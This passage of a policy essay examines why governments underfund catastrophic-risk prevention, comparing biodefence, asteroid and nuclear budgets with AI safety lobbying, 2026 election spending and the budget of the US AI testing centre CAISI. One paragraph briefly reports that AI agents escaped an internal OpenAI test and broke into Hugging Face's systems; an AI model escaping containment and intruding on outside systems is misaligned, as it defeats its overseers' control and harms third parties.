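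By then FTX had gone bankrupt. Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned, and most of the brothers' public health work stopped within days. FTX's charitable fund had promised more than $25 million for biosecurity, some of which never arrived. Some people in Washington had already suspected that Sam was using the pandemic work to win friends before Congress regulated cryptocurrency, and the collapse strengthened their doubts. One adviser to the brothers was certain that Gabe cared about the cause but unsure about Sam.

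### Companies that sell to the stockpile

Vaccine makers have lobbied for longer and for narrower aims. In 2004 the US health department gave VaxGen an $877 million contract for a new anthrax vaccine. Emergent BioSolutions, which made the only licensed anthrax vaccine, saw the contract as a threat to its existence. It paid 52 lobbyists a total of $5.29 million between 2004 and mid-2007, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007) summarises. The department cancelled VaxGen's contract in December 2006 and ordered $400 million of vaccine from Emergent the next year.

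The department blamed VaxGen's poor performance, and the new vaccine did have serious problems, though a former federal biodefence official thought VaxGen would probably have solved them with a little more time. Either way, lobbying was an easy decision for Emergent because it cost little more than 1% of the value of that one order, and the proceeds went to one company rather than being spread across 330 million people.

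Contractors can also change what a safety budget buys. *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2021) reports the newspaper's finding that Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the stockpile's budget over a decade, while masks and other protective equipment repeatedly lost out. An anthrax attack is a real danger, and almost nobody but the government would buy the vaccine. But a company with one product has good reason to lobby for it even when hospitals need something else more.

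The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of drug companies and laboratories, now asks for specific sums across the whole field. The table compares its requests with figures from the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs all four programmes.

| Programme | Enacted for 2026 | White House request for 2027 | Alliance's request for 2027 |
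|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA (developing medicines) | $1,050 million | $654 million | $1,400 million |
| Project BioShield (buying new ones) | $850 million | $725 million | $1,000 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | $938 million | $1,588 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $308 million | $308 million | $410 million |
| Total | $3,208 million | $2,626 million | $4,398 million |

The proposed cut is smaller than it looks, because the White House would move about $105 million of BARDA's staff costs to another budget line. Congress may also reject it. For 2026 the White House asked for about $2.5 billion for these programmes, and Congress provided $3.2 billion, slightly more than in 2025. Although Congress turned down $88 billion of new funding, it has protected this existing $3 billion, which already had contractors and officials to defend it.

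ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that four health agencies need $66.9 billion between 2025 and 2029, twice what they would receive if funding stayed at the level the White House proposed for 2026. Meeting the estimate would raise spending on BARDA's programmes from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in a single year. ASPR adds that appropriations have never met the full requirements. However, the estimate does not account for competing priorities, and an agency that simply wanted a larger budget would have reason to produce a similar one. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply quoted in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, thought the budget lacked a coherent plan for what to do if Congress provided only part of the money.

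### How asteroid defence got its money

Governments sometimes fund work whose benefits are diffuse. For years NASA spent almost nothing on finding dangerous asteroids, but its budget for planetary defence, meaning the detection and deflection of asteroids and comets, then grew about ninetyfold in 16 years. An asteroid warning protects people in every country, most of whom pay nothing for it, and no company sells enough asteroid insurance to want such warnings.

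| Budget year | Planetary defence spending | What NASA was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3 million | Searching with telescopes on the ground |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Planning to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Planning to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | $157 million | Building DART, a spacecraft that would hit an asteroid to change its course |
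| 2024 | $296.7 million | Building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids |

The figures up to 2019 come from Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), and the last figure comes from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

Congress had asked for the asteroid search long before it paid for it. In 1998 it told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across, and NASA did. In 2005 it ordered NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no extra money. For the next five years the search cost less than $4 million a year, less than NASA headquarters staff spent on travel. Some 20 years after the order, astronomers had catalogued only 44% of these asteroids, according to the chairman's statement in Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*.

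Dreier, head of space policy at the Planetary Society, a membership group that lobbies for space exploration, argues that asteroid defence got money when it also served some other purpose. The Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it, when the Maryland laboratory that would build it was running out of planetary missions. Dreier infers Congress's motive from this timing, so that part of his argument is plausible but unproven. His argument is at least not self-serving, since it gives little credit to lobbyists like him.

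Near misses seem to have affected laws and public attention more than funding. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's asteroid search budget doubled for 2014, but the White House had settled that request before the explosion. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* credits Chelyabinsk with spurring interest in the danger, and NASA set up a planetary defence office in 2016. The slides in The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* similarly state that "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding".

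### The fight over NEO Surveyor

The main obstacle to NEO Surveyor was that planetary defence has to compete for money with other space missions, such as those to Mars and Jupiter's moons. Some scientists also do not consider the search for dangerous asteroids to be science. The telescope detects the heat of dark asteroids that are hard to see from the ground. Scientists had promoted versions of it for years before NASA included it in its plans, because of a 2019 report by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and the support of NASA's then administrator, Jim Bridenstine.

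In March 2022 NASA proposed giving the telescope $39.9 million for the following year instead of the planned $174.2 million, which would delay it by two years. Amy Mainzer, the scientist who leads the mission, said it had no technical problems and called the cut "a complete shock". NASA's deputy administrator said the agency had to set priorities. Dreier (2023) notes that NASA's plans for astronauts had by then shifted to the Moon, and asteroid defence no longer helped with those plans.

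The Planetary Society and the National Space Society asked Congress to reverse the cut to NEO Surveyor. *A joint-letter in support of NEO Surveyor* (Dreier, 2022) describes them as the two largest member-supported space organisations in the world. House appropriators then provided enough to "avert catastrophic damage to the project", in the words of the National Space Society. The Biden administration requested $209.7 million for the project for 2024.

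The telescope has been well funded since then. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% but still requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress gave it $300 million. Supporters sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages that year, but they were defending NASA science in general, so their messages are weak evidence of demand for asteroid protection. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that a House committee wants at least $283.7 million for the telescope in 2027.

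Congress funded the telescope even though its benefits are diffuse and may not justify its cost, which is good evidence against the simple claim that diffuse benefits go unfunded. Planetary defence costs each US resident about 90 cents a year, and the telescope will cost $1.2 billion in all. At the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, the telescope would have to save about 85 American lives in expectation to justify its cost to Americans alone, which is far from certain because large impacts are so rare. The rescue after 2022 also counts somewhat against Dreier's rule, because NASA's leaders then had other priorities.

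Public opinion may have helped. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids that could hit Earth should be a top priority for NASA. The Space Review notes that only 12% said the same about sending people to the Moon, yet NASA spends far more on that.

The growth may not last. NEO Surveyor could launch as early as autumn 2027, and in 2025 NASA projected that planetary defence funding would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028. Advocates will then need another mission, or some other reason for NASA and Congress to keep paying.

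### Nuclear weapons and nuclear safety

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. The nuclear measures in Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost at most about 1% as much over the same length of time. This is partly because many of the measures are cheap, such as taking missiles off high alert or promising to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. A small budget for arms control is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a small budget for vaccines.

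Weapons programmes have unusually strong defenders. Northrop Grumman is building a new land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) called Sentinel. Its estimated cost had risen by 81% to about $141 billion by 2024, but the Pentagon kept the programme after a review. The ICBM Coalition is a group of senators from Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, where the air force bases its ICBMs, and from Utah, where contractors do much of the engineering. Congress has repeatedly barred the Pentagon from reducing the number of ICBMs below 400.

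William Hartung, a critic of military spending, calculated that 11 leading contractors for the Sentinel missile spent $119 million on lobbying in 2019 and 2020. That total covers all their lobbying, so it overstates the effort behind Sentinel. Many supporters of the missiles also sincerely believe that deterrence prevents nuclear war. If they are right, weapons spending is also a kind of safety spending. Even so, the difference between lobbying for missiles and lobbying for treaty verification is striking, because verification doesn't create factory work for companies to lobby for.

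Funding for controlling nuclear materials fares better than funding for diplomacy. In 2024 Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains US warheads, $19.1 billion for weapons and $2.6 billion for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. Much of the money for prevention goes to the same national laboratories as the money for weapons, so some of the same local supporters defend it.

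Fear of nuclear war has produced some of the largest protests in American history. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a halt to the arms race, and voters in eight of nine states approved proposals for a nuclear freeze that November. Free riding did not prevent this movement, but its supporters wanted limits on weapons and had little reason to ask for a larger safety budget. Similarly, the Cuban missile crisis 20 years earlier led to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and a treaty banning most nuclear tests, neither of which needed much money.

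Securing the Soviet Union's weapons as it collapsed was expensive. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, but withdrew the plan when colleagues feared that voters would see it as a gift to an old enemy. Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar then won support for up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme later helped deactivate more than 7,000 warheads. It is probably the best example of a near miss leading to safety spending, and it depended on two respected senators who presented the money as national defence.

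Supporters of nuclear weapons can also demand more weapons spending in return for backing arms control. When the Obama administration needed Senate votes for the New START treaty with Russia in 2010, it promised about $85 billion over a decade for the laboratories and factories that maintain US warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, but the spending has continued to grow.

Philanthropists pay for much of the independent work on reducing nuclear risk. Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through it for an international bank of reactor fuel, which would give countries less reason to enrich uranium themselves. He made the gift conditional on governments adding $100 million, and the United States supplied about half of that. Buffett's gift worked better than much of the Bankman-Frieds'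 spending, perhaps because it gave governments a specific project and a deadline.

Funders of work on nuclear risk can also withdraw. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest, announced in 2021 that it would stop its nuclear grants. The charity adviser Founders Pledge has since estimated that philanthropies spend roughly $30 million a year on nuclear security, about $1 for every $3,000 that the government expects to spend on nuclear forces.

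Among the three risks, the one with the deadliest recent disaster did not get the fastest growth in funding.

| Risk | Industry that receives safety money | Salience of past events | Patrons | Funding trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Medium: vaccine and drug companies, laboratories and health departments | Very high during COVID-19, then fading | The Bankman-Fried brothers until 2022, and other large donors | Large requests failed; the main federal programmes stayed near $3.2 billion a year in 2025 and 2026 |
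| Asteroids | Small: a few laboratories and spacecraft builders | Low: Chelyabinsk caused injuries but no deaths | Members and donors of space societies | Up from $3.3 million in 2008 to about $300 million in 2024; likely to fall after NEO Surveyor launches |
| Nuclear risk | Small for diplomacy and verification, larger for securing materials; the weapons industry is far bigger than either | High in 1962 and the early 1980s, lower since | The Nuclear Threat Initiative and a few foundations; MacArthur has left | Philanthropic money has fallen; federal safety money remains small beside growing weapons budgets |

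## Who lobbies on AI safety, for rules and for money

AI attracts far more lobbying than pandemics or asteroids, and both sides of the debate have rich backers. Most of the dispute is over rules, such as whether states may regulate AI and what developers must disclose. Some groups also ask Congress to fund safety work, but they request small sums.

### What companies spend

Washington lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That is about 13 times CAISI's budget. The total is still rising, though it is hard to tell how fast. Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm, cites a later Bloomberg Government analysis that put the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36% on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which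 is more than the $37.2 million reported as a quarterly record at the end of that year, so the two analyses probably counted different things.

Companies also report their total spending on federal lobbying, whatever the subject. The second-quarter figures below come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

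| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | about $1.4 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Google spent $3.57 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and Microsoft spent $2.69 million. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These totals include much lobbying unrelated to catastrophic risk. Meta's lobbyists, for example, worked on child safety, privacy and energy. Disclosure forms list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on, but not the positions it took.

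Most AI lobbyists work for business. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and up from 1,332 in 2022. They did the count for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants more regulation. Because one lobbyist can work for several clients, they also counted lobbyist-client pairs. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairs, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the other 18%. The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or business groups.

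The 82% figure suggests that groups worried about catastrophic risk are a small presence in Washington, since they share the remaining 18% with every union and university that lobbied on AI. But it does not measure opposition to safety rules. A lobbyist counted if a filing mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres even once, and Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 such lobbyists. Some companies also want stricter rules.

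### Two campaign networks

Safety advocates have matched the industry more closely in elections. Their main network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded it and has also led Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbies Congress on AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

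Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network. It may have given twice, because The Verge Today's *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district* (2026) mentions a $20 million gift before the June primary and Reuters reported one in July. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since the gift can pay for the group's other work and free up its remaining money for campaigns.

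The opposing network, Leading the Future, started first, in August 2025. It favors light federal regulation. Its core is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Its largest donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

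NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals for the 2026 elections.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Those who won | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Public First outspent its rival in elections, and its $63 million was more than twice what Congress had given CAISI in three years. Infobae reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, said all the money was on the side of no regulation. That is wrong about elections, but it may be a fair complaint about corporate lobbying.

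The comparison leaves out donors' other political spending. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, contributed $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans.

### The Manhattan primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-sponsored New York's AI safety law and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* (NOTUS) puts Public First's spending in his favour at roughly $13 million, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total from pro-safety groups at $19 million. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across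 the country, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The effect of the $8 million is unclear because forecasters already expected Lasher to win and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, so Leading the Future still faced a winner who supported it.

The spending may still have influenced politicians in ways that a count of winners doesn't measure. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. A legislator who watched Bores lose might decide to leave AI alone, and another might see that legislators who back regulation can expect millions of dollars in help.

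The fight also cost Leading the Future some support. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

### What the November results show

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, but many were running in safe seats. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election.

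Public First's candidates did well in some important races. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, both won seats in the House. But Democrats did extremely well in 2026, winning at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Rutinel beat a sitting Republican, but he might have won without Public First's help, since Democrats even won Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina.

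The election results are better evidence of the limits of the industry's spending. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, who still lost. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

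Opponents of regulation can still block a law in Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats will need at least four Republicans, and President Trump can veto whatever they pass. Blocking an increase in CAISI's budget would be even easier, since its opponents would only have to keep it out of a spending bill that Congress must pass anyway. No organised opponent of CAISI's budget has appeared so far.

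### What voters think about AI

Most American voters are worried about AI. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% said its risks outweighed its benefits. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. The same day, voters in 43 cities approved restrictions on data centres.

It is less clear how much these worries affected votes. In the exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg reported in June, AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

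Opinion probably changed between the two surveys, because people used AI to carry out a series of cyberattacks in 2026. The surveys also asked different questions. Blue Rose asked respondents to weigh AI against issues such as prices and health care, while the exit poll asked about AI directly and combined it with data centres. A voter angry about a higher electricity bill could therefore have called AI and data centres a major factor without thinking about an engineered virus.

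Voters' concern about AI supports rules more clearly than it supports spending. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may want Congress to restrain the companies but have no opinion about funding a testing office at NIST. As with floods, voters might well support the spending if someone described it to them, but a candidate would have to think it worth mentioning.

### CAISI's budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, makes that sum a ceiling, setting aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI but "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research.

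| Measure | Amount for CAISI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations for 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Up to $10 million a year | Law |
| Stopgap for the start of fiscal 2027 | Roughly the 2026 rate | Law until 11 December |
| White House request for 2027 | $28 million | Proposal |
| Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee; would authorise money but not provide it |
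| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

The table takes the White House request from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), whose figure is $1 million higher than the House Science Committee's. The slides describe a rise in CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million and justify it mainly by the goal of American technological dominance, although the work would include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The White House wanted this increase while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so it evidently set CAISI apart from the science programmes it wanted to trim.

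H.R. 9363 would authorise less than the White House has requested. Under the chambers' rules, an authorised sum is also a ceiling, so the bill could keep the centre's funding below the president's request unless Congress changed the figure or waived the rule. Obernolte seems to have seen the problem. Roll Call reported that, besides the amendment for $100 million, he proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that too, saying the right number was not yet clear.

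Obernolte's argument grew stronger in July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a House hearing that week, he said the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was and repeated that CAISI would need closer to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported the larger sum. Five months later, Congress had not passed any increase.

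The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill for 2027 in November. The bill's explanatory statement supports AI research at NIST in general terms. As of mid-November, the committee had not said whether it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described science funding for 2027 as still unsettled.

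For 2026, the White House requested $830 million for NIST and Congress provided $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*. By Gates and Szakal's figures, $663 million of this went to research and construction projects that individual members of Congress had requested, usually for institutions in their own states or districts. That is 66 times what CAISI received. This fits the theory that legislators work hardest for spending their own voters can see.

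### Who asked for more

People have asked Congress to fund AI safety work since at least April 2023, before CAISI existed. That month Anthropic proposed giving NIST another $15 million a year to measure and test AI systems. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, says it campaigned for CAISI's first $10 million, partly by organising a joint letter from more than 80 groups.

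ARI has since organised further letters to the committees that write the spending bills. In May 2025, ARI (2025) and 23 other signatories asked the Senate for an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing. A matching letter went to the House. The signatories included Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute, the Federation of American Scientists and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The sum came from a request NIST had made in March 2024, under President Biden. President Trump's outline budget for 2026 did not mention NIST's AI work.

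In the second letter, from April 2026, ARI (2026) and 25 co-signers asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI but named no sum. They wrote less about preventing misuse of AI and more about competitiveness and the president's AI Action Plan. The software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, signed this one. Anthropic did not, but that is weak evidence that it had changed its mind.

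Eleven organisations signed both letters, which suggests a fairly stable core of support. But signing a letter takes very little effort, so the letters show that these groups want the money but not how hard they worked for it. The groups have little to gain financially, unlike the drug companies in the Alliance for Biosecurity. A few might win research grants or contracts from NIST, but none has a business that depends on CAISI's budget.

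AI companies lobby for public money when they have a use for it. Anthropic, for example, disclosed lobbying on funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI for scientific research. Tanglis and O'Grady note that only three subjects have more lobbyists than AI, and one of them is the federal budget and appropriations. Asking for money is routine in Washington, so safety groups could easily hire people who know how to do it.

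### Other governments, donors and developers

Britain spends much more on a similar office. In April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, which has since become the AI Security Institute. The institute has reported funding of about £66 million a year. Canada's AI Safety Institute, launched in 2024, has C$50 million over five years. The table converts both budgets at 2025 exchange rates.

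| Public body | Approximate annual budget | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | $10 million | 3 cents |
| UK AI Security Institute | $88 million | $1.30 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $7 million | 18 cents |

If the United States matched Britain's spending per resident, CAISI would have about $420 million a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the British institute also awards research grants, and other US agencies test AI models too. But these differences are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap.

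Britain funded its AI safety institute without pressure from a mass movement. In September 2023, Politico reported that a small network of people worried about human extinction from AI had gained influence over Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Advocates may therefore gain more by persuading a prime minister, who usually has a majority in Parliament, than by persuading a US president, whose budget Congress can ignore.

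Private donors also pay for AI safety research directly. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million within five months, four times CAISI's annual budget. Private money can fund research that governments neglect. Neither a foundation nor CAISI can require a company to hand over its unreleased models for testing, though developers may be more willing to share secrets with a government office.

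Nobody outside the companies knows how much developers spend on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team within a year. Infobae reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at the White House in September 2026 to internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The agreement could lead to considerable private spending, but a company could cut back without breaking any law.

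### Whether anyone lobbies for safety spending

Organised groups now lobby for public spending on AI safety. ARI's coalition, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and at least two leading developers have all asked for it. The claim that no such lobbying exists was closer to the truth before 2023, when the federal government had no AI safety office to fund and few people in Congress had heard of the risks.

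It is still largely true of big sums. The largest amount a member of Congress has publicly proposed for CAISI appears to be $100 million a year. Shulman and Thornley's programme would spend up to ten times that on AI. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Their list included testing and safety, but they gave no separate figure for either, and most of the list concerned innovation.

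Campaigners also put far more visible effort into lobbying for rules than for money. In November, for example, the business leaders' group Leadership Now Project published a plan for the new Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, it called for mandatory incident reports, government power to stop dangerous models and rules on AI companies' liability.

Disclosure forms do not record the amounts that lobbyists request, so some advocates may be asking for larger sums in private. But that would be an odd strategy for groups that publish their other demands and need public support. A member of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group of more than two dozen, could file a formal request for the 2028 budget on the advocates' behalf.

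## Whether collective action explains the shortfall, and where the analogies fail

Advocates with tens of millions of dollars have asked Congress for very little safety money, which counts against the view that free riding explains small safety budgets. Shulman and Thornley give a short version of that explanation. They argue that a safer world would benefit many people but that few benefit from working for one, because whoever does the work bears much of the cost and gets a small part of the benefit. They add that people find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a global catastrophe could be, and that politicians have little to gain from preventing one.

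Free riding can explain a small budget only if several things are true together:

1. Prevention is a public good, so people enjoy it whether or not they helped to get it.
2. One person's effort hardly changes what the government does.
3. No patron pays for the lobbying, and no private reward draws people into it.
4. The opponents of prevention are few, rich and organised.
5. Lobbying largely decides what governments spend.

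Large unorganised groups sometimes get what they want. In 1966, Congress made carmakers meet safety standards, although individual motorists had little reason to campaign for them.

### Testing the premises

Prevention is mostly a public good for countries as well as people, so governments may wait for one another to pay. The United States has little reason to wait, since by Shulman and Thornley's figures, the benefits to Americans alone would justify the full cost of their programme. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may form a privileged group in Olson's sense, with enough at stake to provide some global public goods whatever others do. If governments were free riding, the largest country should pay the most. Asteroid detection roughly fits this pattern, since NASA pays for most of the searching. AI testing does not, since Britain has a fifth of the US population but spends several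 times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI.

The claim about individual effort holds for nearly everyone, but it applies equally to campaigns for laws and campaigns for budgets, because a law that prevents a catastrophe is also a public good. Free riding therefore cannot explain why campaigners put so much more effort into laws than into budgets.

AI safety campaigners do not lack patrons either. Public First Action had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Pandemic campaigners lost their main patron when FTX collapsed, so the premise is closer to the truth for them. A patron's money may also achieve less than its size suggests. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that large donations attract opposing donations, and that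 a much smaller sum can derail a campaign. He adds that the fight over AI has led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position on it.

AI safety has rich opponents, but they oppose rules, and nobody has organised against CAISI's budget. FedScoop describes interest from both parties in increasing it. The strongest resistance to one proposal that would have funded the centre came from safety advocates. Leicht describes the proposal, a 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act. It would have strengthened CAISI and turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, but it would also have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan.

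Leicht liked the draft but concedes that it would almost certainly have failed anyway. The advocates may have been right to think they could get a better deal later. Still, the money attached to the federal rules did not persuade them to give up protecting state rules.

Support in Congress does not guarantee funding. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. The controls often had support from both parties, but in early 2025 the bureau still lacked the money to enforce them properly and relied on outdated computer systems. The comparison is imperfect because the controls reduce chipmakers' sales, which gives those companies a reason to prefer weak enforcement.

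Lobbying probably affects budgets less than the free-riding explanation requires. Funding for asteroid defence grew ninetyfold with only a small lobby, and Britain funded its AI institute without a mass movement. In Baumgartner's study of 98 federal issues, the side with more money won only slightly more often. Emergent's successful lobbying over anthrax vaccine is evidence that lobbying matters more, although in that case one company was defending its sales to one department.

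Free riding is a good explanation of why the public has not organised, but it does little to explain why the patrons and officials who did get involved asked for so little money.

### Taxpayers and the missing safety industry

Applied to taxpayers, collective action theory predicts too much public spending, because recipients press for money and taxpayers barely resist. If this were the only influence on spending, the United States would have too many vaccine stockpiles and AI testers. The theory predicts a small budget only where no organised group expects to receive the money, so we still need to explain why no AI safety industry has pressed for contracts.

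The simplest answer is that the contracts are too small. A company that expected to win a quarter of CAISI's $10 million and keep a tenth of that as profit would earn $250,000 a year, barely enough to pay for one experienced lobbyist. If CAISI had $1 billion, the same company would earn $25 million and could easily afford a lobbying team, as vaccine makers have long been able to do. An industry able to defend a large testing budget may therefore appear only after Congress has provided one, much as many groups for the elderly appeared after Medicare.

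The people who do the testing are also badly placed to lobby. Federal law bars agencies from spending public money on campaigns to influence Congress. Some of the best-known testers outside government are nonprofits such as METR, which depends on donations and has no shareholders who would profit from a contract. The developers have more expertise than anyone, but they spend billions on computing, so a share of $10 million gives them little reason to lobby.

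Safety rules could create the missing industry. Ball proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and that developers who opt in be shielded from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would then have paying clients and a reason to lobby. But they would have more reason to lobby for rules that made their services necessary than for a bigger CAISI, which might do similar work without charging developers.

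### Consumers and pollution victims

Consumers usually have little at stake in the policies that cost them money. US sugar policy, for example, costs each American roughly $10 a year. People have much more at stake in catastrophic risk, although one person's contribution to reducing it still has little effect. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within a decade. At the lowest value of a statistical life they use, removing that risk would be worth $70,000 to each person. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, it is far more than consumers lose on sugar.

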